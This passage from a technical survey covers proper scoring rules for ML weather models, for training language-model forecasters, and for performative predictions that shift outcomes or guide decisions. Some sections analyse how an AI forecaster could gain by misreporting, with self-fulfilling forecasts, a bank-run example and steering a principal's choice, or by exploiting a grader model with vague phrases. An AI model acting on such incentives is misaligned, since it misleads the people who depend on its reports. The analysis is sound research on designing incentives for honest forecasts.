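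Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, made a similar comparison outside weather forecasting. They simulated a swirling fluid, rising smoke, reacting chemicals and a quantum fluid, all in two dimensions. For each system, they trained one network with the CRPS and another with flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples from the joint distribution. Each network had about 80 million parameters and the same limit on training time.

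The main test was coverage, or how often the models' prediction intervals contained the true value. If a model's 90% intervals contain the true value 78% of the time, its coverage error at that level is 0.12. For forecasts of the next four time steps, the average coverage error for smoke was 0.12 with the CRPS and 0.28 with flow matching. For the quantum fluid, it was 0.04 with the CRPS and 0.24 with flow matching. Flow matching was slightly better on the other two systems. The CRPS networks also produced samples more than 40 times faster.

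But the flow-matching networks, unlike the CRPS networks, worked on compressed versions of the fields. When Greenbury and colleagues trained flow matching on the full fields, its coverage became broadly comparable to theirs. The compression therefore seems to explain most of the difference, so the result is not good evidence that a marginal objective is better than a joint one.

The study is also a weak test of whether the models learned the dependence between values, because coverage measures one value at a time and the simulated systems are essentially deterministic. A perfect forecast of such a system would assign probability 1 to a single outcome, so its marginal distributions would determine the whole joint distribution. The researchers also computed energy scores and power spectra for longer forecasts, and the two approaches had broadly similar results on both.

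Even for single values, coverage got worse in some CRPS runs while the validation loss kept improving. The researchers therefore used a different proper score, designed for prediction intervals, to choose which saved version of each network to keep.

### Models in daily use

ECMWF and Google both run weather models trained this way. ECMWF put AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts, into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It trained the first version on an "almost fair" CRPS, which mixes the fair formula with a little of the ordinary one. The fair formula alone is flawed because, with two samples, the loss is 0 whenever one exactly equals the outcome, no matter how far off the other is.

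ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* says that AIFS ENS beats the centre's physics-based ensemble on most measures of accuracy and reliability up to about two weeks ahead. It also says that the model's plots of tropical cyclones can contain "disconcerting gaps".

ECMWF has since stopped relying on single-location scores alone. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025) found that scoring forecasts at several spatial scales improved small-scale variation without reducing forecast skill. The second version of AIFS ENS, which uses this loss, went into operation on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues report that the new loss and other changes reduced artefacts and made atmospheric structures more realistic.

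Google's operational model, WeatherNext 2, uses the FGN design. A version for cyclones ran live during the 2025 hurricane season. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, this version gained more than a day of lead time over other leading models in forecasting track, intensity and wind structure.

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model gave the best live intensity forecasts for most lead times in 2025, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, DeepMind also had the season's most accurate track forecasts in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific.

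These results are weaker evidence about learned dependence than the original FGN experiment. Google trained the cyclone version directly on records of nearly 5,000 storms, so its loss explicitly covers the storms' positions and strengths. In the original experiment, the tracks came from ordinary weather fields that FGN had learned without any cyclone records.

Good scores also depended on giving the models the kind of input they were trained on. In May 2026, ECMWF changed how it estimates the current state of the atmosphere, which forecasts use as their starting point. When Clare and colleagues started the first version of AIFS from the new estimates, its errors in near-surface temperature rose by up to 20%. Google's *Model deprecation* warns that WeatherNext 2 may lose accuracy for the same reason. ECMWF trained the second version of AIFS further on the new estimates, which removed most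 of the loss in accuracy. A small loss remained for Arctic temperatures, probably because the new data included few winter examples.

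## Language models trained and judged with scoring rules

A language model usually forecasts one question at a time by writing a number. It has nothing like FGN's shared noise vector to link its answers, so if each answer is scored separately, the relations among them depend on whatever the model has learned. Most training experiments so far concern single probabilities, and even there the choice of scoring rule and the details of training affect what the model reports.

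### Five rules, one model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule. All five were trained on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether a candidate would win an election. For each question, the model read summaries of articles published before the forecast date, wrote out its reasoning, and gave a probability. The researchers then tested every version on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question.

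They trained the model by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, and the software computed a reward for each one from its final probability and the outcome. Each reward was the negative of a loss, so higher was better. The software subtracted the eight responses' average reward from each reward, then adjusted the model to make the above-average responses more likely and the others less likely.

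Besides the log and Brier scores, the researchers used the spherical score and two "beta" scores, which concentrate the penalty on certain probabilities. Beta(2,8) mainly penalises errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) mainly penalises errors near 0.5. Under Beta(8,8), the penalty for a small error at 0.1 is less than a thousandth of the penalty for the same error at 0.5.

The table gives the results on the test questions. To compute the calibration error, the researchers sorted forecasts into ten bins and averaged the gaps between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Lower is better for all three measures. Tokens are the word fragments a language model writes in.

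| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |

For comparison, a forecaster who answered every question with 28.5%, the overall frequency of "yes", would have a Brier score of 0.204 and a log score of 0.598.

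All five versions had better Brier scores than the original model, but most of the differences between them are small, and each row comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. This time the log-trained models had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, which reverses the order in the table, but runs under the same rule differed by as much as 0.0047. The results were more consistent on the log score, where all three log-trained models beat all three Brier-trained ones. If the two rules were equivalent, this would happen one time in twenty.

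Beta(8,8) did worst on all three measures. Most of these events were unlikely, so honest forecasts were often in the range where this rule hardly penalises errors and gives a weak training signal.

The comparison has other limits. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much as the spherical one, so the models did not use equal computing power. The researchers also used the same training settings for every rule instead of tuning them for each.

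They estimated how much of each improvement came from less bias, less random noise, and more information about the outcomes. Brier training gained more from information than log training did, while log training reduced bias and noise more. This pattern held across the three seeds, although the estimates rely on a statistical model of the forecasts. The pattern suggests that someone who can average many forecasts might prefer a different training rule from someone who acts on a single forecast.

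### Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread

The usual training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues deliberately left out the division.

Subtracting the average reward keeps honest reporting optimal. The average over the eight responses includes one eighth of each response's reward, so subtracting it leaves seven eighths of that reward minus an amount that depends only on the outcome and the other seven responses. A response can't influence that amount, so the same probability still has the highest expected reward. Ye and colleagues prove that, for a model working from fixed evidence, subtraction makes the expected training update slightly smaller but does not change its direction.

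Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can change the direction of the training update because the spread of the rewards depends on the outcome. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.7 chance of rain, and half of the model's responses say 0.6 while half say 0.8. If it rains, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If it stays dry, their scores are 0.36 and 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The division therefore cuts the weight of a dry day relative to a rainy one by more than half.

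Ye and colleagues derive the resulting target for large groups of responses. They divide each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescale the results to sum to 1. Here the results before rescaling are 0.7/0.06 and 0.3/0.14, so training pushes the model towards 0.84 instead of 0.7. Once the model's responses centre on 0.84, the target rises to about 0.93, and it keeps rising towards 1.

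Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in experiments that used the log score. They first made artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes", and trained a minimal model that chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. With division, the model learned to answer 0.99 for every category with a probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every one below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without division.

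They then trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a certain feature of a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy on these yes-or-no predictions was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

With more than two outcomes, division can also flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, it made forecasts too confident. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with the log score and measured the Brier score summed over all outcomes, which ranges from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731. After training, it scored 0.687 without division and 0.779 with it, so training with division made the forecasts worse than no training, even though the reward was based on almost the ordinary log score.

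To keep rewards finite, the software treated any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. Ye and colleagues show that this makes the log score improper in theory. Because the penalty for being wrong is capped, a forecaster who believes an event has less than about a 0.27% chance gets the best expected score by reporting zero. The Brier score is always finite, so it needs no cap.

Some training methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its original version. Turtel and colleagues left out this penalty as well, because training would otherwise have to balance better forecasts against similarity to the original model.

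### Paying only the winner

Many forecasting competitions give a prize only to the person with the best score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rewards exaggeration. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and her only rival reports 0.9. If she honestly reports 0.8, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, so she believes she has an 80% chance of winning.

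People do exploit this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, run by the data science site Kaggle, said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot always make the honest report strictly best. Once the rival reports are fixed, a forecaster's report determines only which outcomes make her win. There are finitely many such sets of outcomes but infinitely many probabilities she could believe, so different reports must often give her exactly the same chance of winning.

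Their solution is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning the prize. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between the rival's Brier score and her own. In the example, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning, by her own estimate, if she honestly reports 0.8, and a 49.4% chance if she reports 0.95. Subtracting the rival's score keeps honest reporting the best strategy for the same reason that subtracting the group's average does. Dividing each forecaster's score by the total would not, because the total depends on the outcome.

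The lottery often gives the prize to the less accurate forecaster. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose running one lottery per event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows. Honesty remains optimal if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. A whole predictive model usually violates that condition because it also describes how events depend on each other.

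The same problem could arise in training. If the software reinforced only the best of the eight responses, it would reinforce the one with the highest probability whenever the event happened and the one with the lowest whenever it didn't. For an event with a 0.7 chance, it would reinforce the highest probability 70% of the time, and the model would tend to become overconfident.

### Better evidence or better reporting

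Training may improve a model's score by helping it find better evidence or draw better conclusions from that evidence. Ye and colleagues call the first closing the information gap and the second closing the reporting gap, and training can do both. Their full training method improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, and they designed an experiment to separate the two sources of improvement.

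They saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after. They gave each set to both versions of the model, which had to forecast from those articles without searching further. The table gives the resulting Brier scores.

| Model that makes the forecast | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
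| After training | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Changing the articles improved the score by about 0.015, and changing the forecaster improved it by about 0.06, so most of the gain came from the forecaster's reporting. Two models from other companies, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also forecast slightly better with the articles that the new searches found after training.

The trained model was better by 0.035 even with no articles, so some of its improvement must come from general habits, such as how confident it is when it has little information. A smaller reporting gap may reflect better reasoning rather than greater honesty.

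The researchers also trained a version on only one forecast date per event. It scored 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the version that forecast the same events on several dates. The advantage was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event. A proper scoring rule can score all of an event's forecasts against its one outcome, because each forecast has its own best answer given what was known on its date. Training on several dates is a simple case of training a model to answer across situations.

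### A distribution over one quantity

A forecaster can predict a number by giving probabilities for several ranges instead of one yes-or-no probability. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B how much faster a new program for a graphics chip would run than a reference program. The model assigned a probability to each of eight ordered ranges.

One version of the model received a training reward of 1 for rating the correct range most likely. Two others received the same reward plus a second term, based on the Brier score over all eight ranges for one and a version of the CRPS for the other. The reward for the correct range gives the model no reason to misreport its probabilities, because it is equivalent to the zero-one score, which is proper.

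The original model had a calibration error of 0.441. Training with the Brier term reduced this by 0.106, compared with 0.025 for the CRPS term and 0.031 for training with only the reward for the correct range. Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to help more because it penalises near misses less than distant ones. Its smaller scale may partly explain why it didn't. A forecast that puts all its probability on a range next to the correct one loses 1 under their Brier score but only 1/7 under their CRPS, so the CRPS term had less influence on the total reward.

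They also used the forecasts to choose which programs to test on a real chip. On average, testing the most promising programs found one with 82.9% of the best available speed-up. Brier training raised this figure by 2.1 percentage points, while the other two rewards lowered it by about 1 point. These changes are hard to distinguish from noise, since the original model's result had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three repetitions.

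### Confidence in an answer the model chooses

Many questions have no short list of possible answers. Someone who asks for the name of a river could get thousands of different replies, and a model can't give a probability to each. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to give one answer and a confidence, q, that the answer is correct. Its reward is

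c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score.

If the chosen answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to report is p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct and reporting its confidence honestly.

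The correctness term is needed because, under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. The log score would reward this strategy even with the correctness term. An honest answer with a 0.5 chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. The wrong answer would have the higher expected reward whenever the model's best guess had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper scores avoid the problem if the correctness term has enough weight.

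Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. With a reward for correctness alone, it answered 63.0% of test questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. With the combined reward, the figures were 62.1% and 0.03. On mathematics problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

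A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, so it distinguished right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, its calibration error was still 0.21, though much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained on correctness alone.

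The improvement came mostly from the reward. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on the original kind of question only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

### Several answers at once

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the reward to a list of answers, each with its own confidence. A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis may want such a list. The model receives one point for each correct answer, minus the average Brier score of its confidences. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on medical cases, questions with missing information, and programming tasks.

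They compared the lists with sets of three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer. On the programming tasks, the average number of distinct correct programs rose from 0.89 to 1.38, and the model wrote about half as much text. On the questions, the right answer appeared in 27% of the lists, compared with 22% of the sets. The medical lists also covered more of the correct diagnoses, but the accuracy of the first diagnosis fell from 55% to 43%.

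The next table shows calibration errors. The "whole list" columns are for the probability that at least one of the three answers is correct. The "first answer" columns compare the models trained to give three answers with those trained to give one, all trained with confidence scores.

| Task | Whole list, trained on correctness only | Whole list, trained with confidence scores | First answer, model gives three | First answer, model gives one |
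|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical cases | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Questions with missing information | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Programming | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Scoring the confidences helped a lot on medical cases, moderately on programming, and little on the questions. On the questions, giving three answers made the confidence in the first one much less reliable.

Puri and colleagues describe the list as a distribution over which answers are correct, but the confidences give only its marginal distributions. The model can't report how the answers depend on each other and has no incentive to work it out, as with separate forecasts for the hospital's two power lines.

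The measure for the whole list adds an assumption about this missing information. If only one answer can be correct, the researchers add up the confidences, which is right. If several can be correct, they compute

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃),

which is the probability that at least one answer is correct if the answers are independent. Three programs for the same task are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misunderstands the task may get all of them wrong. If each has a 0.5 chance of working and they always work or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.875. A perfectly honest model would then seem badly overconfident. The error of 0.26 on programming may therefore partly reflect the formula, though the confidences in individual programs were poorly calibrated too.

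The model could instead state the probability that at least one answer is correct, and the software could score that probability like any other forecast. A questioner could elicit the whole joint distribution by using random spot checks on groups of answers.

### Whether the answers fit together

De Finetti showed that scoring each answer separately with the Brier score discourages inconsistent confidences, such as 0.7 and 0.6 in two answers that can't both be correct.

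Damani and colleagues tested for this kind of inconsistency. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidences attached to each distinct answer, and added up the averages, which should total no more than 1. For the model trained with the combined reward, the totals were close to 1 on the kind of question it had trained on. On other kinds they were often above 1, though less so than for the model trained on correctness alone. When the researchers held an answer fixed and had the model repeat its analysis, the confidence usually changed little.

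Confidences can pass this test and still be wrong. In Puri and colleagues' experiment on questions with missing information, the model tended to make its three confidences sum to 1, which is consistent. But the correct answer was among its three answers only 27% of the time, so a well-calibrated total would usually have been far below 1. The researchers think the model already tended to do this before training and did not explore enough alternatives to stop.

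To test a model's beliefs about events that can happen together, a questioner also has to compare marginal, conditional and joint probabilities, because adding up the probabilities of competing answers can't test those beliefs. For example, if a model gives the hospital's first power line a 0.7 chance of holding, and the second a 0.9 chance if the first holds, it should give a 0.63 chance to both holding.

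Even this test can't establish that the distribution is the one the model believes. A model that falsely treated the lines as independent could give 0.7, 0.7 and 0.49, which are consistent with each other, and only a joint score would penalise it.

### Reports in prose

A report in ordinary language can describe possibilities that a questioner didn't think to list. Language models' basic training already applies the log scoring rule to each next word, which by the chain rule scores the joint distribution of the whole text. But it scores predictions against what people wrote, which may not be true. Wu and Hartline (2024) note in *Elicitation GPT* that this kind of training can score "I don't know" below a wrong answer, because the phrase is rare in the data.

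One proposal is to score the claims that a text makes. The example is peer grading, in which students review each other's homework and an instructor reviews some of the same work. A language model first reads the instructor's reviews of many solutions to one problem and summarises them as a list of points, such as "the proof omits a case". For each solution, it then records whether the instructor's review agrees with, disagrees with, or does not address each point, and does the same for the student's review. A proper scoring rule compares the two records, using the frequency of each point in the instructor's reviews as the starting probability.

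One of their rules treats a student's silence as a report of that starting probability. Higher scores are better. Suppose 20% of solutions omit the case. A student who says nothing about the point gets 0.5. One who says the case is missing gets 1 if correct and 0.375 if wrong, and one who says it isn't missing gets 0.625 if correct and 0 if wrong. A student with no special knowledge expects 0.5 from every option, so she can't gain by guessing.

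The text score is proper because the numerical rule is, but Wu and Hartline assume that a student either knows the truth about a point or knows only its usual frequency. Suppose a student has partial knowledge and thinks there is a 30% chance that the case is missing. She expects a score of 0.5625 from saying that it is and 0.5 from silence, so she does best to assert something she considers probably false. The rule is still proper for eliciting whether the mistake is more likely than usual, but a reader would take her sentence to mean much more than that.

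An AI system's predictive model consists largely of partial beliefs, and a review with only three possible readings for each point can't convey whether the system's probability is 30% or 90%. Averaging the results across points also scores each point separately, so the system has no incentive to describe correctly which mistakes tend to occur together.

Wu and Hartline found strong agreement between their method's ranking of student reviews and an instructor's. The text scores agreed with the instructor better than conventional scores for the students' numerical ratings did. They also agreed with the students' overall course grades better than the instructor's own scores of the reviews did. These results are evidence that the method measures something useful about the students, but not that it encourages honesty, since the students did not write their reviews to maximise these scores.

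The incentive also depends on the language model that reads the reviews. The model chooses the points to be scored, so a true and important observation that is not on its list earns nothing. It may also misread a claim, though random mistakes do limited harm. Under the rule above, if the model confused agreement with disagreement 10% of the time, an informed student would lose a fifth of her expected advantage over silence, but honesty would still be her best choice.

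Systematic mistakes by the reader are more serious. If the reader took a vague phrase to agree with whatever the instructor had said, writers would do best to use that phrase everywhere. A system trained on the score for long enough could discover such phrases by trial and error. Wu and Hartline suggest that training on text scores might be harder to manipulate than training on human ratings, but they did not test this.

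## Forecasts that change events or guide decisions

The language models in these experiments forecast elections, gene effects and chip speeds, none of which depended on what the models wrote. When publishing a forecast or acting on it can change the outcome, strict propriety no longer guarantees an honest report. The forecast may affect the outcome directly, as when predicting a bank run helps cause one, or through a decision maker who uses it to choose an action.

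### A report that moves its own target

Suppose a system publishes a probability p that a concert will sell out, and the publicity changes the actual probability to 0.3 + 0.5p. If the system reports 0.6, the actual probability becomes 0.6, so the report is self-consistent, meaning it matches what the system believes once the report is public. If the system reports 0.2, the actual probability becomes 0.4, so the report is wrong once it is published.

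The self-consistent report has an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the system reports 1 instead, the concert sells out with probability 0.8, so this false report has a better expected score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The expected score for a report of p is 0.30 − 0.10p, which improves as p rises.

The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the reported probability and q is the probability of the event after the report. The first term is the error in the report, and the second is the uncertainty of the event. A weather forecaster can reduce only the first. The system in the example adds 0.04 to the first term by reporting 1, but cuts the second from 0.24 to 0.16. Under the log score, it would not report 1, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite, but its best report would still be about 0.82, and the concert would then sell out with probability 0.71.

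In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a form of influence under which that probability is the only self-consistent report, but another report has a better expected score. This happens even when changing the report always changes the event's probability by a smaller amount. They also prove that if one draws the form of influence at random from a suitably smooth family, the best report is almost never a self-consistent one strictly between 0 and 1.

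The tangent picture of proper scoring rules explains why. Let H be the rule's entropy, the arch in that picture, and let f(p) be the probability of the event after a report of p. The expected loss is the height at f(p) of the tangent that touches the arch at p:

H(p) + H′(p)(f(p) − p).

At the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the derivative of this expression is zero. This gives

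p − f(p) = f′(p) · H′(p)/H″(p).

The left-hand side is the error in the report, which is zero only if a small change in the report would not affect the event or if the arch is flat at p. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(p)(p − ½), so a system whose reports tend to be self-fulfilling will report a probability further from ½ than the event's actual probability.

The same formula limits the error under the Brier score. If changing the report by some amount changes the event's probability by at most L times that amount, the error is at most L/2. In the concert example, L is 0.5, so the error can be at most 0.25, and it is actually 0.2. If L were 0.2 and the self-consistent report were still 0.6, the best report would be 0.633, and the event would then have probability 0.607.

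Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear relationships between the forecast and the resulting probabilities, and found the best report for 948 of them within the time limit. The average distance between the reported and resulting distributions was 0.10, about the effect of moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, the distance exceeded 0.138. Real influence need not be linear or as strong as in these random examples, so the results show only that substantial errors are easy to produce.

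### When several reports are self-consistent

Even a rule that elicited only self-consistent reports could give a system a reason to prefer one outcome to another. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent, with expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A report of 0.1, which leaves the bank probably safe, therefore scores the same as a report of 0.9, which probably ruins it. Under the paper's formula, a report of 1 has the best (lowest) expected score, 0.054, and makes a run 94.6% likely.

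A training method can avoid this incentive by treating the outcomes as fixed while it adjusts the report. For example, developers could repeatedly publish a forecast, record the outcomes, and retrain the system on them. In the concert example, a system that starts at 0.5 would learn to report 0.55, then 0.575, and would approach 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such procedures lead to self-consistent reports under suitable conditions. In the bank example, a system that starts below 0.6 would end at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 would end at 0.9. The starting point would determine the result, regardless of which run of events is easier to predict, but the bank might still fail.

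Reinforcement learning that scores each published forecast against the outcome that followed rewards the forecast's influence on that outcome as well as its accuracy. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways the incentive to influence outcomes could return. A model might learn to search for reports that score well, developers might keep whichever trained models perform best in use, or a model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it can affect events.

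### Changing the score

For a single yes-or-no event, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules for which H′/H″ is small everywhere, which requires the stakes to grow exponentially with the reported probability. They also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. If L is 0.5 and the error must stay below 0.01, a rule of the kind they use penalizes a small misreport near ⅔ about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near ½. A system trained on it could become much worse at forecasting events with probabilities near ½.

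With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every form of influence of a given strength. The unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the influence. This is a serious limit for whole predictive models, since even two yes-or-no variables have four joint outcomes.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers an event with a baseline probability, where publishing a report moves the probability part of the way from the baseline to the report. The concert example fits this model, with a baseline of 0.6 and a movement of half the distance. Chan tries adding an audit, which imposes an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the report and the baseline. If the penalty is half the squared distance, the best report in the concert example under the Brier score falls from 1 to 0.7. If the penalty is ten times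 larger, it falls to 0.61.

No finite penalty of this kind brings the report exactly to 0.6. Close to 0.6, the penalty is almost flat, while the Brier score still improves as the report rises. Chan proves that the same is true of other strictly proper rules for any baseline except 0, ½ and 1, and proposes giving the forecaster a constant score minus the audit penalty. The constant score gives the forecaster no reason to influence the event, so an honest report is best. But the entire incentive then comes from the audit, which has to detect departures from a probability that the auditor was trying to learn. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

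More basically, the baseline may not be self-consistent. In Chan's second model, confident forecasts make events less certain, as happens when voters stay home because their candidate seems sure to win. If the baseline is 0.9 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the event's probability falls to 0.644. The constant rule rewards this report, although it would badly mislead anyone who relied on it.

Another method scores only the error in the report and removes the part of the Brier score that reflects uncertainty. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to estimate the error without knowing the true probability. The scorer needs at least two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast. With exactly two outcomes y₁ and y₂, coded 0 or 1, their estimate simplifies to

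(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

Its expected value is (p − q)². In the concert example, the expected score is 0 for a report of 0.6 and 0.04 for a report of 1, so the honest report scores better. Every self-consistent report has an expected score of 0, so the forecaster also has no incentive to prefer one over another. Boeken and colleagues give a similar estimate based on the energy score, which extends the method to joint forecasts of several numbers.

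The main drawback is the need for repeated outcomes under the same conditions. A hospital that publishes one forecast for a treatment can observe many patients, but a forecast of whether a particular bank will fail has only one outcome to observe. Outcomes that influence each other, such as infections in one household, would also bias the estimate.

### Asking what each action would do

A questioner can often avoid self-fulfilling forecasts by asking about the consequences of each possible response. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above ½, and many infections occur exactly when there is no distancing. Then no single forecast can be right, because a high one prevents the infections and a low one allows them. But a forecaster can correctly predict few infections with distancing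 and many without it.

Such conditional forecasts work if the report affects the outcome only through the chosen action. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists, if we know only which variables can affect which others. A report that frightened people into staying at home would violate the condition, even if the government did nothing.

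A predictive model consists of such answers. But the principal, the person who asks for the forecasts, normally takes only one action. Suppose an expert believes that action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1, and that the principal will choose the action with the better forecast. If she reports honestly, the principal chooses A, and her expected Brier score is 0.24. If she reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, he chooses B and never tests her false report about A, so her expected score improves to 0.09.

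Her report about the chosen action was correct in this case, but under a different decision rule even that report can be wrong. Suppose the principal chooses B if its forecast is at least 0.2, and otherwise chooses A. The expert then does best to report 0.2 for B. Her expected score is 0.10, which includes a penalty of 0.01 for lying about B. Boeken and colleagues prove that essentially no ordinary scoring rule is proper for every way a principal might respond to the forecasts, even when the forecasts affect outcomes only through his choice.

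### Giving every action a chance

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, determined which scores work for a principal whose decision rule is known. Let P be the expert's reported table of probabilities, with an entry P(i, o) for each action i and outcome o. Let D_i(P) be the chance that the principal takes action i after seeing the table. In terms of losses, a rule that avoids certain infinite scores is proper exactly when the loss after action i and outcome o is

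H(P) + h_P(i, o)/D_i(P) − Σ P(j, k) h_P(j, k),

where the sum runs over all actions j and outcomes k. As in the theorem for ordinary forecasts, H is concave and h_P is a supergradient, which supplies the tangent. The function h_P must also be zero for every action that the principal has no chance of taking. The rule is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave.

Dividing by D_i(P) stops the expert from gaining by steering the decision. Her loss includes the term h_P(i, o)/D_i(P) with probability D_i(P), so D_i(P) cancels in her expected loss. The expected loss is then linear in the probabilities she believes, so the tangent argument works as before.

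If every action always has some chance, a strictly proper rule exists. The simplest version takes any strictly proper score for the chosen action and divides it by the chance of that action. Suppose the principal takes the action with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest expert has an expected loss of

0.9 × (0.24/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09/0.1) = 0.33.

If she reports 0 for A, her expected loss rises to 0.69. This is because she now expects a loss of 0.60 on A before weighting, and the weights make A count fully no matter how rarely the principal takes it.

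The outcomes in the theorem can be combinations of variables, so with a joint score the method can elicit the whole joint distribution for every action on a finite list. It works like the random spot checks on questions, except that the answers influence which action the principal checks, and the weights correct for this.

To get this information, the principal must sometimes take an action he believes is worse. In the example, this lowers his chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55. He can make the drop smaller by giving B only a 1% chance, but he then has to multiply the losses on B by 100. If the expert reports 0.1 for B and it succeeds, her loss of 0.81 becomes 81. Training on such losses would be very noisy, and Hudson points out that very small chances require very large amounts of data. The principal must also know the exact chance of taking each action and be willing to take whichever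 one is drawn. Few people would accept even a small chance of taking an action that could cause a disaster, though that may be the action they most want to know about.

No strictly proper scoring rule exists if the principal never takes some action and changing only the forecast for that action would not change his decision. This applies to every decision rule that picks the action with the best forecast.

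### What good advice can reveal

A principal who always takes the best-looking action can still get honest advice if he rewards success as well as accuracy. Chen and Kash discuss a rule that Othman and Sandholm proposed in 2010, in which the expert's reward is

y − (p − y)²,

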